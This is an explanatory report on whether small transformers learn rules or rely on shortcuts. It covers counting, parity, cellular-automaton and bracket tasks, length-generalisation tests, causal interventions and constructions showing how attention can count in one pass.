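# Do transformers learn the rule or match patterns? Evidence from small counting and sequence-generation tasks

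## The question, the models and the tasks

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts what comes next. It is the standard design for large language models. People disagree about whether transformers learn the rule behind their training examples or pick up patterns that happen to fit them. This is hard to settle using ordinary text because nobody can write down the full rule for English, so researchers train small transformers on tasks, such as counting, whose rule can be stated in one sentence.

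Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained small transformers to report, after each letter a, how many a's had appeared so far. The training sequences held fifty a's, so the correct output ran from 1 to 50. Several versions of the model got every count up to 50 right and every count from 51 to 100 wrong. The training data also contained the list from 1 to 100 in order, and the models reproduced it perfectly, so the errors were not due to missing number words.

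Such a model might have learned to add one for every a. It might instead have learned fifty separate associations, each linking a particular number of a's to one number word. Both would give the right answer on every training sequence, but only adding one would give an answer when there is a fifty-first a.

In this report, a *rule* is a procedure that gives the right output for every valid input of the task, including inputs unlike the training data. A *shortcut* is a procedure that gives the right output on the training data but fails on some other valid inputs. "Pattern-matching" is a looser term for relying on a shortcut. The *training range* is the set of lengths, counts and symbols that occur in the training data, and an input beyond them is *out of range*. Both definitions of procedures cover only valid inputs. For example, a model with no symbol for 101 cannot output 101, so a row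 of 101 a's is not a fair test of whether it counts.

### How a transformer computes

A transformer takes *tokens* as input. In a language model these are words or pieces of words, and in the small tasks they are single letters, numbers or signs. The distinct tokens a model can receive form its *vocabulary*, whose size is m. For each token the model stores a list of d numbers, called an *embedding*, which starts out random and changes during training. The length d is the *embedding dimension*. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with an embedding dimension of 512 and, for translation between English and German, a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) used only 12 tokens and two dimensions, so each token's embedding is a point on a plane.

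Their model is small enough to trace from input to output. Its data are sequences of plus signs and whole numbers from 0 to 10, in which every plus sign is followed by the most recent even number. Given 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the correct next token is 6. The embedding of the final plus sign contains no information about the 6, which is three places earlier, so the model has to bring that information forward.

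*Attention* does this. From the vector at each position the model computes three new vectors, by multiplying it with three matrices that training has shaped: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the model multiplies the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is a score for each j. After scaling the scores down by a constant, it applies a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

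output(i) = w(i,1)·v(1) + w(i,2)·v(2) + … + w(i,i)·v(i)

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, also describe attention as a weighted sum over the current and earlier tokens, with some complications in how the weights are computed. In Mahajne and Moldwin's trained model, the query of a plus sign gives high scores to the keys of even numbers, with higher scores for those later in the sequence. Nearly all the weight at the final plus sign therefore falls on the 6, and the attention output is close to a copy of the value vector for 6. The model adds this output to the plus sign's own vector, and the sum lands in a region of the plane where the last stage of the network gives 6 the highest probability.

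Attention computes a weighted average, which works better for retrieving one item than for counting. Suppose a has the value 1, b has the value 0, and all weights are equal. The average is then two thirds for both a b a and a b a a b a, although the second sequence has twice as many a's. Another part of the network has to convert this proportion into a count.

The *feed-forward layer* is the obvious candidate. It is a small network that processes the vector at each position separately, using the same weights at every position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant, sets negative results to zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds another constant. It cannot move information between positions, but it can transform the information that attention has brought to each one. Attention and the feed-forward layer together make up one transformer layer. Mahajne and Moldwin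 used a single layer and Chang and Bisk used up to four, while the original design had six on the input side and six on the output side. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In a single attention layer as described so far, shuffling the earlier tokens does not change the average at the last position, so such a model could not determine which of two even numbers came later. Designers therefore use a *positional encoding*, which gives the model information about each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding. Mahajne and Moldwin's model adds a learned vector for each of its eight positions. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, instead rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the rotation between two tokens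 reflects the distance between them.

Transformers with no positional encoding (NoPE) can still infer something about position, because each position averages over itself and the tokens before it, so later positions average over more tokens. This fails on a row of identical a's, because the average of identical vectors is the same vector however many there are. Chang and Bisk explain that RoPE does not help, since it changes only the weights, and identical vectors have the same average under any weights. Adding a distinct token at the start of the row solves the problem, so formatting can determine whether a model can count correctly on its training examples.

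### How an LSTM computes, and where the two differ

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is twenty years older than the transformer. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed it as an improved recurrent network, meaning one that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries forward a vector of fixed length, the *hidden state*. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, write the scheme in two lines:

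new hidden state = f(old hidden state, current token)

prediction = g(new hidden state)

The function f is the same at every step. In an LSTM it contains *gates*, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh for each token and uses as multipliers. In the version now in common use, one gate sets how much of the old memory survives, one how much new information enters, and one how much of the memory reaches the prediction. With the first gate at 1 and a fixed amount entering for every a, the memory holds a running tally. (Strictly, an LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a memory cell and an output. "Hidden state" covers both here.)

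For a transformer, the corresponding line is shorter:

prediction = f(all tokens so far)

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that a transformer can recalculate what it needs from the entire past at every step, whereas a recurrent network has only its hidden state. Most of the differences between the two designs on counting tasks stem from this. If an LSTM has not registered an a by the time it reads the next token, it cannot recover it later. That constraint favours solutions that update a tally as each token arrives. A transformer may also find such a solution, but its architecture does not push it towards one, since the a's are still available when it has to answer.

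LSTMs and transformers also differ in how many steps of computation can build on one another. An LSTM applies f once per token, so a sequence twice as long gets twice as many steps. In a transformer, all positions go through a layer in parallel, and a result computed at one position can be used at another only in the next layer. A four-layer model therefore has four such steps whether the sequence has ten tokens or a thousand. It can get more steps by writing intermediate results into its output and reading them back, if its training includes that. Vaswani and colleagues chose the parallel design in 2017 because the step-by-step order of recurrence prevents parallel work within a training example, which matters most when sequences are long.

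### Next-token training

Both designs can learn from the same exercise. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of their textbook, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. During training, the procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the model's weights slightly, so that this token becomes more probable. The penalty at each position is the *cross-entropy*, which in this setting is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

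probability 0.9 on the correct token: penalty −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11

probability 0.1 on the correct token: penalty −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30

The *training loss* is the average penalty, about 1.20 for these two positions. It depends only on the probabilities, so a model that adds one for each a and a model with fifty separate associations have the same loss on rows of fifty a's if they put equal probability on the right number words.

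### The tasks

Most of the evidence comes from a few task families. The table gives an example of each and lists parity, a special case of modular addition, on its own line.

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a queried token | a a b b a c c d a | 4 |
| Counting aloud | a a a a | 1 2 3 4 |
| Reproducing a quantity | D D D T | R R R, then an end marker |
| Modular addition (modulo 5) | 2 1 0 3 4 | 0 |
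| Parity | 1 0 1 1 | 1 |
| Retrieving an earlier item on cue | 5 3 8 7 + | 8 |

In the task of counting a queried token, the model must output how many times the last token of the input, the query, occurs in the input, including the query itself. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, use this task to study how the difficulty depends on vocabulary size m, embedding dimension d and input length. Vocabulary size matters because the model has to distinguish the queried token from every other token that might have been the query. The token embeddings can all be orthogonal to one another only if d is at least as large as m; otherwise some must overlap.

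In the counting-aloud task from the opening case, the model must give an answer after every token. Chang and Bisk also train models on a selective version, in which each of several letters has its own running count, and a modular version, in which the count restarts after every ten tokens.

In the quantity-reproduction task, the model reads some D's and a trigger token T, and must then produce the same number of R's and end the sequence. The task uses no number words. Grant and colleagues took it from an experiment with people whose language lacks explicit number words. Since every response token is the same R, the only sign of the model's count is where it ends the sequence.

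Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. The example sums to 10, which is 0 modulo 5. Parity is the modulo 2 case, where the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat both as state tracking, where each token updates a current state and the model must report the final one. They compare the tokens to moves in a chess game or assignments to a variable in a program. These tasks have a practical advantage over plain counting because the possible answers stay the same however long the input gets, so a model's errors on long sequences can't be explained by answers it never had to give in training.

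The plus-sign task, retrieval on cue, requires the model to find one item and copy it, without accumulating anything. Yehudai and colleagues similarly contrast counting with finding a particular string in a long text. A transformer of fixed size can in principle find the string at any text length and with any vocabulary, because a single attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) can pick out the match. To count, the model must combine information from every matching token into an exact whole number.

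### Why researchers use such small tasks

Researchers use generated tasks mainly because the correct answer is known for every possible input, including inputs that no training set contains. They can also choose exactly which counts, lengths and symbols to give the model, whereas with natural text they can rarely be sure that a test sentence doesn't closely resemble one in the training data. Ebrahimi and colleagues add that they can vary the number of states and the sequence length independently, without language understanding or quirks of a dataset affecting the result. Small models also take little compute to train, so researchers can train them many times. Ebrahimi and colleagues did more than 200,000 training runs, and Mahajne and Moldwin trained their model in 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop.

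Small models are also easier to inspect. Mahajne and Moldwin's network has 12 tokens and 8 positions, so there are only 96 possible input vectors. They could plot all of them, along with every query, key and value, without compressing anything. Nobody can do that for a model with hundreds of dimensions and dozens of layers.

Results from models and tasks this small may not carry over to larger ones. Mahajne and Moldwin analysed one trained model from one random starting point, and they acknowledge that two dimensions would not be enough for language modelling. It can also be unclear why a small transformer fails. It may be that no setting of its weights carries out the rule, that training did not find a setting that does, or that training stopped too soon. Chang and Bisk repeated every experiment from five starting points, typically for 312,500 or 625,000 steps, and still could not rule out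 improvement with further training.

Large language models differ from these networks in size and training data, and they can write out intermediate steps, so their counting ability should be measured separately. Yehudai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini and Gemma models, as well as small transformers they trained from scratch.

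## How a test tells a learned rule from a matched pattern

Researchers usually evaluate a trained model by measuring its accuracy on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. This detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that uses a shortcut that works across the whole training range, because the fresh examples lie in that range too. A model with fifty separate associations, as in the opening case, would score 100% on any new row of up to fifty a's.

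In *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), the two spacings in each training sequence are deliberately made equal. On such sequences, the rule and a shortcut that uses only position are both perfectly accurate, but the shortcut fails on test sequences where the two spacings differ. The paper proves that training avoids the shortcut if the spacings vary enough from one sequence to the next.

### Thirty-three errors in ten thousand

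An older study of a number puzzle shows that high accuracy can hide gaps in what a model has learned. The look-and-say sequence begins 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221, and each term describes the one before it. For example, 1211 consists of one 1, one 2 and two 1s, so the next term is 111221. *Abstraction, Reasoning and Deep Learning* (Zadrozny, 2022) treated generating each next term as a translation problem. The training data were two million pairs, with inputs of up to 15 digits that used only 1, 2 and 3. In one of the 2021 experiments, an attention-based network made 33 errors on 10,000 test items, an accuracy of 99.67%.

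Zadrozny also gave the trained networks the terms of the puzzle itself. One of these was 1113213211. To apply the rule, first split it into runs of the same digit:

111 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 11

Then write the length of each run, followed by its digit:

31 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 21

The right answer is therefore 31131211131221. One network produced 31131221, which leaves out three groups from the middle and describes the shorter number 1113211. The digits 3 2 occur twice in the input. After describing the first 3 2, the output skips to the digits that follow the second, so the network may have treated the first 3 2 as the second.

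A tired person might do that too, but the same network also turned 11 into 112211, where the rule gives 21. Nobody who knew the rule would write six digits, since 11 is a single run and each run produces two digits. Another network handled 1113213211 correctly but turned 1 into 1122.

Zadrozny seems to have built the training items from 15-digit strings by shortening every run of four or more identical digits to three. The input 11 was therefore shorter than any training item, although 1113213211 was not. It is also unclear which network made the 33 errors. The attention-based networks made between 33 and 158 errors per 10,000 items, so all of them were at least 98.4% accurate.

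Zadrozny argues that a network that had found the rule would have made no more errors. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar argument about arithmetic, claiming that any accuracy below 100% proves that the model learned a statistical pattern instead of the rule.

Requiring perfect accuracy on longer sequences seems too strict a test of whether a model has learned the rule. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a single attention head to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. With rotary encoding, its average attention peaked at the correct place in every run and at every length they tested. Accuracy still fell from 100% to 83% as sequences grew from 12 tokens to 48, because attention was spread over more tokens and less of it went to the right one.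 The model's errors at 48 tokens come from carrying out the right procedure imprecisely, not from having the wrong procedure. The kind of error is therefore better evidence of whether a model has learned the rule than the error rate is.

### Tests that separate the two

A better test is to use inputs for which the rule and a likely shortcut give different answers, or to examine how the model reaches its answer.

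| Test | What the researcher changes | A shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Longer inputs | Length or count, beyond the training range | A separate stored answer for each count |
| Held-out values | A value or combination inside the range that training omitted | Stored answers for the cases in the training data |
| Counterfactual inputs | The usual regularities of the input | Stopping after a typical length, whatever the instruction |
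| Withheld part of the rule | Which entries of the rule's table the training loss covers | Copying the answer of the most similar case |
| Causal intervention | The model's internal activity | A right answer that comes from some other procedure |

### Longer inputs

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives an example of failure on longer inputs, in which a model trained on four-letter strings received a five-letter string and returned a four-letter answer. Success on longer inputs would rule out a separate stored answer for each length, but it wouldn't show what happens beyond the longest length tested.

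Failure on longer inputs is harder to interpret because they contain positions the model wasn't trained on. The model might have learned the right procedure but fail because its position codes don't work at those positions. The test would then be measuring a flaw in how the designers number the tokens.

Singh and colleagues show that the objection can be correct. They trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. When the model had a separate learned vector for each position, accuracy was 100% at those lengths and about 7% at longer ones, where guessing would give 5%. Training never uses the vector for the seventeenth position, so the vector holds no learned information and no procedure that relies on it could work there.

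If untrained codes were the whole explanation, training the codes would cure the failure. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, tried this. They trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. During training they numbered the tokens with random values between 1 and 2,048, in increasing order, so that even a short sequence could contain position 1,900. Taking the best of 30 runs for each task, with an encoding based on relative distances, they found:

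| Task | Ordinary positions | Randomised positions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 58.3% | 95.1% | 50% |
| Parity | 51.8% | 52.2% | 50% |
| Simple modular arithmetic | 21.8% | 28.1% | 20% |

So position codes explain most of the failure on reversal but almost none of the failure on parity. That makes sense, because the parity of a string doesn't depend on the order of its digits. But the parity result doesn't prove that the model failed to learn the rule. Ruoss and colleagues point out that attention also becomes less sharply focused on longer sequences, which could make even a correct procedure fail.

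Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, used random fractions from a fixed interval as positions, so the positions in longer inputs stay within the same interval. Their models copied inputs of twice the training length with roughly 80% accuracy, while a model with no positional encoding reached about 20% at one and a half times the training length.

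Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, avoided new positions by keeping every sequence at 256 tokens. They changed only the gap between ten tokens and the place where the model had to copy them. Accuracy was high for the gaps used in training, 15 to 25, and fell outside that range, fastest with rotary positional encoding and slowest with no positional encoding. Untrained positions can't explain the drop, because the model had seen every position in training.

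New symbols in the test inputs can also confound the results, but careful design can avoid this. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), some inputs contain tokens that act as addresses, and the longer test inputs add positions but no new addresses. The experiment also compares nine positional encodings, so a failure is less likely to be due to one bad choice of encoding.

Recurrent networks have no position codes, but they can also fail on inputs longer than those in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes this to hidden states that the networks never reached in training. Failure on longer inputs is good evidence that a model hasn't learned the rule only when researchers have accounted for these other causes, for instance by trying several position encodings or using only positions the model saw in training. Even then,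 the result may depend on the task, because transformers can extend some rules to longer inputs much more easily than others, as a later section explains.

### Held-out values inside the range

Researchers can avoid the length problem by leaving a gap inside the training range. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues on three-digit addition. No number in the training data began with 5, although 5 appeared in the other places. The transformer still did fairly well on sums with a leading 5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the simplest procedure for a transformer treats all digits alike, so it also works for the missing case.

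The same paper describes a less encouraging result from Jelassi and colleagues, whose addition models handled long numbers well after training on a few long examples. The models still failed on lengths that were within the training range but missing from the training data.

In a cleaner test by Zhou and colleagues, the model read 20 bits and had to output 1 only if all of them were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, and any zero was among the first 15. Checking all 20 bits and checking only the first 15 both fit this data perfectly. The test inputs had zeros only among the last five bits, and the transformer got 100% of them right. A single attention layer can search the whole input for a zero, whereas ignoring five positions would require extra mechanisms.

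A held-out combination can also separate a rule from similarity. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used items with two features. The first feature was A or B, and the second was X or W. The model saw AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and then had to label BX. The simplest rule uses only the first feature, so it gives BX the same label as BW. Overall similarity gives a tie, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

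Small transformers followed the simple rule when they learned the labels during training. When the labelled examples appeared only in the input, the models split evenly between the two labels, as expected if they were relying on similarity. The same architecture can therefore follow a rule or rely on similarity, depending on whether its information comes from training or from the input.

A fair test of this kind uses new combinations of familiar parts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* also reports a model that trained on the letters A to M and then failed on N to Z. In one example, its intermediate step consisted of letters from the first half of the alphabet, although the correct step contained only N and Q. But if a letter never occurs in the training data, training doesn't adjust its input embedding for the task. As with the untrained position codes, the failure is therefore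 weak evidence about whether the model had learned the transformation for the letters in its training data.

Passing a held-out test rules out an exact lookup table, but the model may still be interpolating between training examples. If it has seen rows of 19 and 21 symbols, it might get a row of 20 right by blending its answers for those two lengths, without counting.

### Counterfactual inputs

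A counterfactual input breaks a regularity that held throughout training, which tests whether the model depended on it. Zhou and colleagues used such inputs on a model that counts from one number to another. Given a start and an end, such as 2 and 5, the model must produce 2 3 4 5 and then an end marker. A model trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on counts of 100.

That is a strong result on longer inputs, but it doesn't show what makes the model stop. In an ordinary count from 2 to 5, the number 5 is always the fourth output, comes right after 4, and matches the end number in the prompt. The model might use any of these facts to stop, but the intended procedure uses only the match with the end number.

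To tell these possibilities apart, Zhou and colleagues replaced the count with random numbers and recorded the model's prediction at each place. Suppose the prompt is still 2 and 5, but the numbers after it are 9, 3, 5. The intended procedure predicts 2 after the prompt, 10 after the 9, 4 after the 3, and the end marker after the 5. A procedure that stops after four numbers would not predict the end marker there, because only three numbers have followed the prompt.

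They ran four checks on one model for each maximum training length, choosing models that did well on longer counts. All the models were nearly perfect at starting with the right number and at adding one to whatever came last, both inside and outside the training range. Stopping was less reliable. Models trained on short counts often failed to produce the end marker after the end number in long sequences. The weaker models also stopped too early, even at lengths within the training range.

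The test therefore locates the fault in one step of the procedure, which an overall accuracy score could not do. The result also fits the models' behaviour on real counts, where Zhou and colleagues trace failures on long sequences to end markers that come too soon.

A model that passes this test can't be using a procedure that needs the preceding numbers to be in order. Failure is weaker evidence, because a jumble of random numbers is not a valid input for the counting task. A model could follow the rule on all valid inputs and still fail the test.

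### Withholding part of the rule

None of the tests so far fully rules out that the model answers by resemblance to its training cases. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) constructs a task in which relying on resemblance must give the wrong answer.

The task is to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 150, a cell's new value is the parity of the old values of the cell and its left and right neighbours. The rule's table has eight entries, one for each pattern of three bits. Gray withholds one entry by making the training loss ignore the model's prediction for the cell wherever that pattern occurs, at any time step, so the model never receives the right answer for it directly.

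Suppose the withheld pattern is 111, for which the correct output is 1. The other seven patterns have these outputs:

| Bits that differ from 111 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| Two | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 |

The three nearest patterns all point to the wrong answer, because changing one bit always changes the parity. A vote among all seven is also wrong, by four to three. More generally, let each pattern vote with a weight that depends on how many bits differ, w₁ for one bit, w₂ for two and w₃ for three, where closer patterns never weigh less than more distant ones. The votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one are then

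3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

This can't be positive, since w₁ is at least as large as w₂ and w₃ is not negative. The same holds for each of the eight patterns. Gray proves similar results for several standard similarity-based methods, which score 0% on the withheld entry.

A transformer can do better because it predicts four time steps in a row and feeds its own predictions back in. If it gets a withheld cell wrong at one step, it uses wrong neighbour values to predict other cells at the next step, and the loss covers those cells. Gray checked that two steps determine the missing entry uniquely and that one step does not.

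Gray trained two-layer transformers and measured *holdout accuracy*, the accuracy on cells where a withheld pattern occurs. A run counted as a success if its holdout accuracy was at least 70%.

| Setting | Mean holdout accuracy | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 150, all eight patterns in turn, 50 passes through the data | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150, the six patterns with no success so far, 220 passes | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |
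| Rule D, 8 of 32 entries withheld, 50 passes | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D, predicting only one step | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

The best Rule 150 models reached 100%. Rule D looks at five cells instead of three, which leaves 24 visible entries to learn from instead of seven. The proof about similarity doesn't cover Rule D. The 63.1% in the last row is about what always guessing the same value would score (62.5%), so the information came from the later steps.

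This result rules out the claim that transformers can only answer by similarity to patterns they have seen. The training signal contained enough information to work out the missing entry, so the result doesn't show a model inventing a rule from nothing. Gray presents it as a proof of possibility and doesn't claim that large language models do the same when they train on text.

### When the training data fit two rules

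Gray's Rule 150 runs with the same training length differed only in the random starting point and the missing entry, yet some recovered the entry and others didn't. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of variation on a larger scale.

The models read a string of brackets and labelled it true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under the *equal-count* rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the *nested* rule, the brackets must also pair up properly, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner. The training set contained only strings on which the rules agree, such as (()), which is true under both, and (((, which is false under both. To tell which rule a model had learned, the test used 1,000 strings that are true under the equal-count rule but false under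 the nested rule, such as ))((.

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, varying the number of layers, the number of attention heads, the weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), the initial weights and the order of the data. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the training kind. On the deciding test they came apart:

- 66 of the 270 (24.4%) followed equal-count perfectly.
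- 28 (10.4%) gave the nested answer at least 90% of the time, and only three of these did so every time.
- 18 appeared to go by the first bracket alone, answering true if it was an opening one.

The remaining models were somewhere in between. The first-bracket group is the oddest, because its procedure gets half of the false training strings wrong, so these models can't have relied on it for those. They used it only for unfamiliar strings, and no test inside the training range could have revealed it.

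Success depended heavily on depth. Of the 66 perfect equal-count models, 61 had one layer, five had three and none had two. Chance also played a part. With all settings fixed, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data could move the score on the deciding test by more than 90 percentage points.

The LSTMs were more uniform than the transformers. All of them gave the nested answer on more than 60% of the deciding strings, so none had learned equal-count. This suggests that the LSTM design favours nesting, but size may also have played a part, since the LSTMs had about 250,000 adjustable numbers and the transformers had 53,000 to 153,000. A model that scored just above 60% would still have departed from the nested rule on almost 40% of the deciding strings.

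Finding out what transformers tend to learn therefore takes many training runs, over several depths and settings. Someone who trained a single one-layer transformer on this task would probably conclude that transformers compare totals. With a three-layer model, the conclusion could depend on the random seed.

How researchers summarise their runs also matters. Ruoss and colleagues report the best of 30 runs, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reports the best of five for each configuration. Taking the best run is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can learn a task at all, but it reveals little about how often training succeeds. Li and colleagues measured that by counting every run.

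### Causal interventions

A model's answers alone don't reveal which procedure produced them, however many are correct. A causal intervention tests a specific hypothesis about the procedure. For example, the hypothesis might be that a model counting a's keeps a running tally in a particular internal vector. To test this, researchers can run the model on three a's, save the vector, and substitute it for the corresponding vector in a run on seven a's. If the vector holds the tally, the count after the next a should be 4 instead of 8. If the output is still 8, either the tally is elsewhere or there isn't one. A later section describes how Grant and colleagues use such interventions on models that reproduce a quantity.

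A cruder version removes a component and measures how much accuracy falls. Gray did this with two Rule 150 models that had reached 100% holdout accuracy. Without the first layer they scored 13% and 21%, and without the second they scored zero. Both layers are necessary, but this doesn't show what either computes. A successful swap is stronger evidence because the proposal predicts a particular new answer, whereas almost any damage can lower accuracy. Even a successful swap may fit more than one description of the procedure.

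The results can also depend on the inputs. When Li and colleagues forced every attention head in their bracket models to spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens, accuracy on strings like those in training fell by only 0.6% on average. The effects on the deciding strings were substantial and only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effects on familiar strings.

Some of those effects went in an unexpected direction. Models with heads that picked out where a string breaks the nesting rule tended to give nested answers. In models with one type of these heads, flattening the attention reduced the nested answers, as expected if the heads helped carry out the rule. In models with another type, flattening increased them, so the attention pattern had apparently been working against the rule it seemed to track. If an intervention changes nothing on familiar inputs, that result is therefore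 weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, and researchers need to repeat the intervention on inputs where the rule and the shortcut disagree.

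## How a transformer can count in one pass

A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps must compute the count in a single pass through its layers. An attention average can stay the same when every count doubles, as in the earlier example of a b a and a b a a b a.

Yehudai and colleagues show that this happens with any sequence, and not only when the attention weights are equal. Take a sequence and write it twice in a row. In a layer with no positional information, a token's score depends only on the token and the query, so both copies of a token get the same score. The attention output for the doubled sequence is then

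(2·exp(s₁)·v₁ + 2·exp(s₂)·v₂ + …) / (2·exp(s₁) + 2·exp(s₂) + …)

where s₁ and v₁ are the score and value of the first token, and so on. The twos cancel, which leaves the output for the original sequence. This happens whatever the queries, keys and values are, so training can't get round it. If every position can attend to the whole sequence, it also holds for any number of layers. In a language model, where each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, it holds at the last position of a single layer. Deeper layers can escape it, because the tokens in the second copy have more text behind them than those in the first.

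Proportions survive doubling, so they are easy. A model that only has to decide whether a's outnumber b's never needs a total.

To turn a proportion into a count, the model needs either the sequence length or a token that always occurs exactly once. With a start marker in front of the nine letters a a b b a c c d a, the marker's share is 1/10 and the share of a is 4/10, so there are four a's per marker. Doubling the letters behind a single marker changes the shares to 1/19 and 8/19, and the ratio correctly rises to eight. Chang and Bisk point out that formal descriptions of what transformers can compute often take this step for granted. In one such description, the sequence length is calculated as 1 divided by the average attention on the first token, and the counting operation assumes a start marker.

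### Two ways to count the a's

In the 2026 version of their paper, Yehudai and colleagues describe two ways for a one-layer transformer to count how many times a queried token appears in a sequence. In the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", the query is the final "a" and the answer is 4.

The *Histogram* method gives each symbol its own coordinate, so a is (1, 0, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The query attends equally to all nine tokens, and the average is

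(4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9)

These are the shares of a, b, c and d. The model adds the attention output to the query's own vector, which gives (13/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9). One way for the feed-forward layer to pick out the queried letter's share is to subtract 1 from each coordinate and set negative results to zero. This leaves only 4/9, in the first coordinate. Multiplying by 9 gives 4.

If all the training sequences have nine tokens, the model can store the 9 as a fixed weight. It would then answer 4 for the doubled sequence too, since 9 × 8/18 is 4. Using a fixed length is a shortcut if longer sequences are valid inputs. To follow the rule, the model must get the length from the input. Histogram also needs at least as many dimensions as symbols, and a later section covers models with fewer dimensions.

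The *CountAttend* method makes the query attend only to tokens that match it. Suppose a matching token gets a score of S and any other token gets 0. After softmax, each of the four a's has the weight

w = exp(S) / (4·exp(S) + 5)

For large S this is close to 1/4. The construction obtains this value with a positional encoding that marks the last token. That token's value vector has a 1 in a reserved coordinate where all other tokens' value vectors have a 0, so the attention output in that coordinate is w. The feed-forward layer then computes 1/w.

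The five other letters cause a small error, because 1/w is exactly 4 + 5·exp(−S). With S = 5 this is 4.03, which rounds to 4. With S = 2 it is 4.68, which rounds to 5. The error grows with the number of non-matching tokens, so a score high enough for short sequences can be too low for long ones. With S = 5 and four a's among 1,000 tokens, 1/w is about 10.7 instead of 4. Yehudai and colleagues show that S has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. They expect this to make training harder and to strain numerical precision.

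### Why large counts are hard

CountAttend has another problem when the count is large. The weights for counts of 4 and 5 are 1/4 and 1/5, which differ by 0.05. The weights for 49 and 50 differ by only about 0.0004, and the feed-forward layer has to turn that into a difference of one in the count.

Each of the layer's hidden units, the numbers it computes between its two matrices, adds one bend to a function made of straight pieces. The layer needs many bends to follow the curve 1/w. Yehudai and colleagues use four hidden units for each possible count, or 200 units for counts up to 50. They also prove that the layer's width must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n.

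A width that grows in proportion to n looks too high. The proof relies on the claim that no straight piece can run from one count to the count three below it and still round correctly. But the line that is exact at 97 and 100 gives 98.02 and 99.02 in between, and both round to the right number. If each piece is as long as correct rounding allows, the same argument gives a width that grows roughly with the square root of n. The practical conclusion still holds, because a layer of fixed width can't invert the weight for sequences of every length.

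The bound also assumes that the feed-forward layer outputs the count as a number. Many trained models instead choose among separate tokens for 1, 2, 3 and so on. The last stage can then give each candidate k the score

2k − k²·w

When w is 1/4, the candidates 3, 4 and 5 score 3.75, 4 and 3.75, so the model can pick 4 without inverting w. But this method requires a precise value of w. At a count of 50, the right answer scores only 0.02 higher than 49, and an error of about 0.0002 in w is enough to change the answer.

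### What transformers can express

Transformers can use averages to do much more complicated things than count one queried token. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2026) prove that transformers can check any condition built from polynomial inequalities between token counts, combined with "and", "or" and "not". These transformers need no positional encoding, only a marker that occurs once, at the end of the input.

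One example is the condition that the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's. The nine-letter sequence has ten tokens including the end marker, and the shares are 0.4 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.1 for the marker. One attention layer computes these shares and makes them available at every position. The feed-forward layer then keeps the value 0.4 at positions that hold an a and replaces it with zero elsewhere. Four of the ten positions now hold 0.4, so the next attention layer averages the ten values to get 0.16, the square of the share of a.

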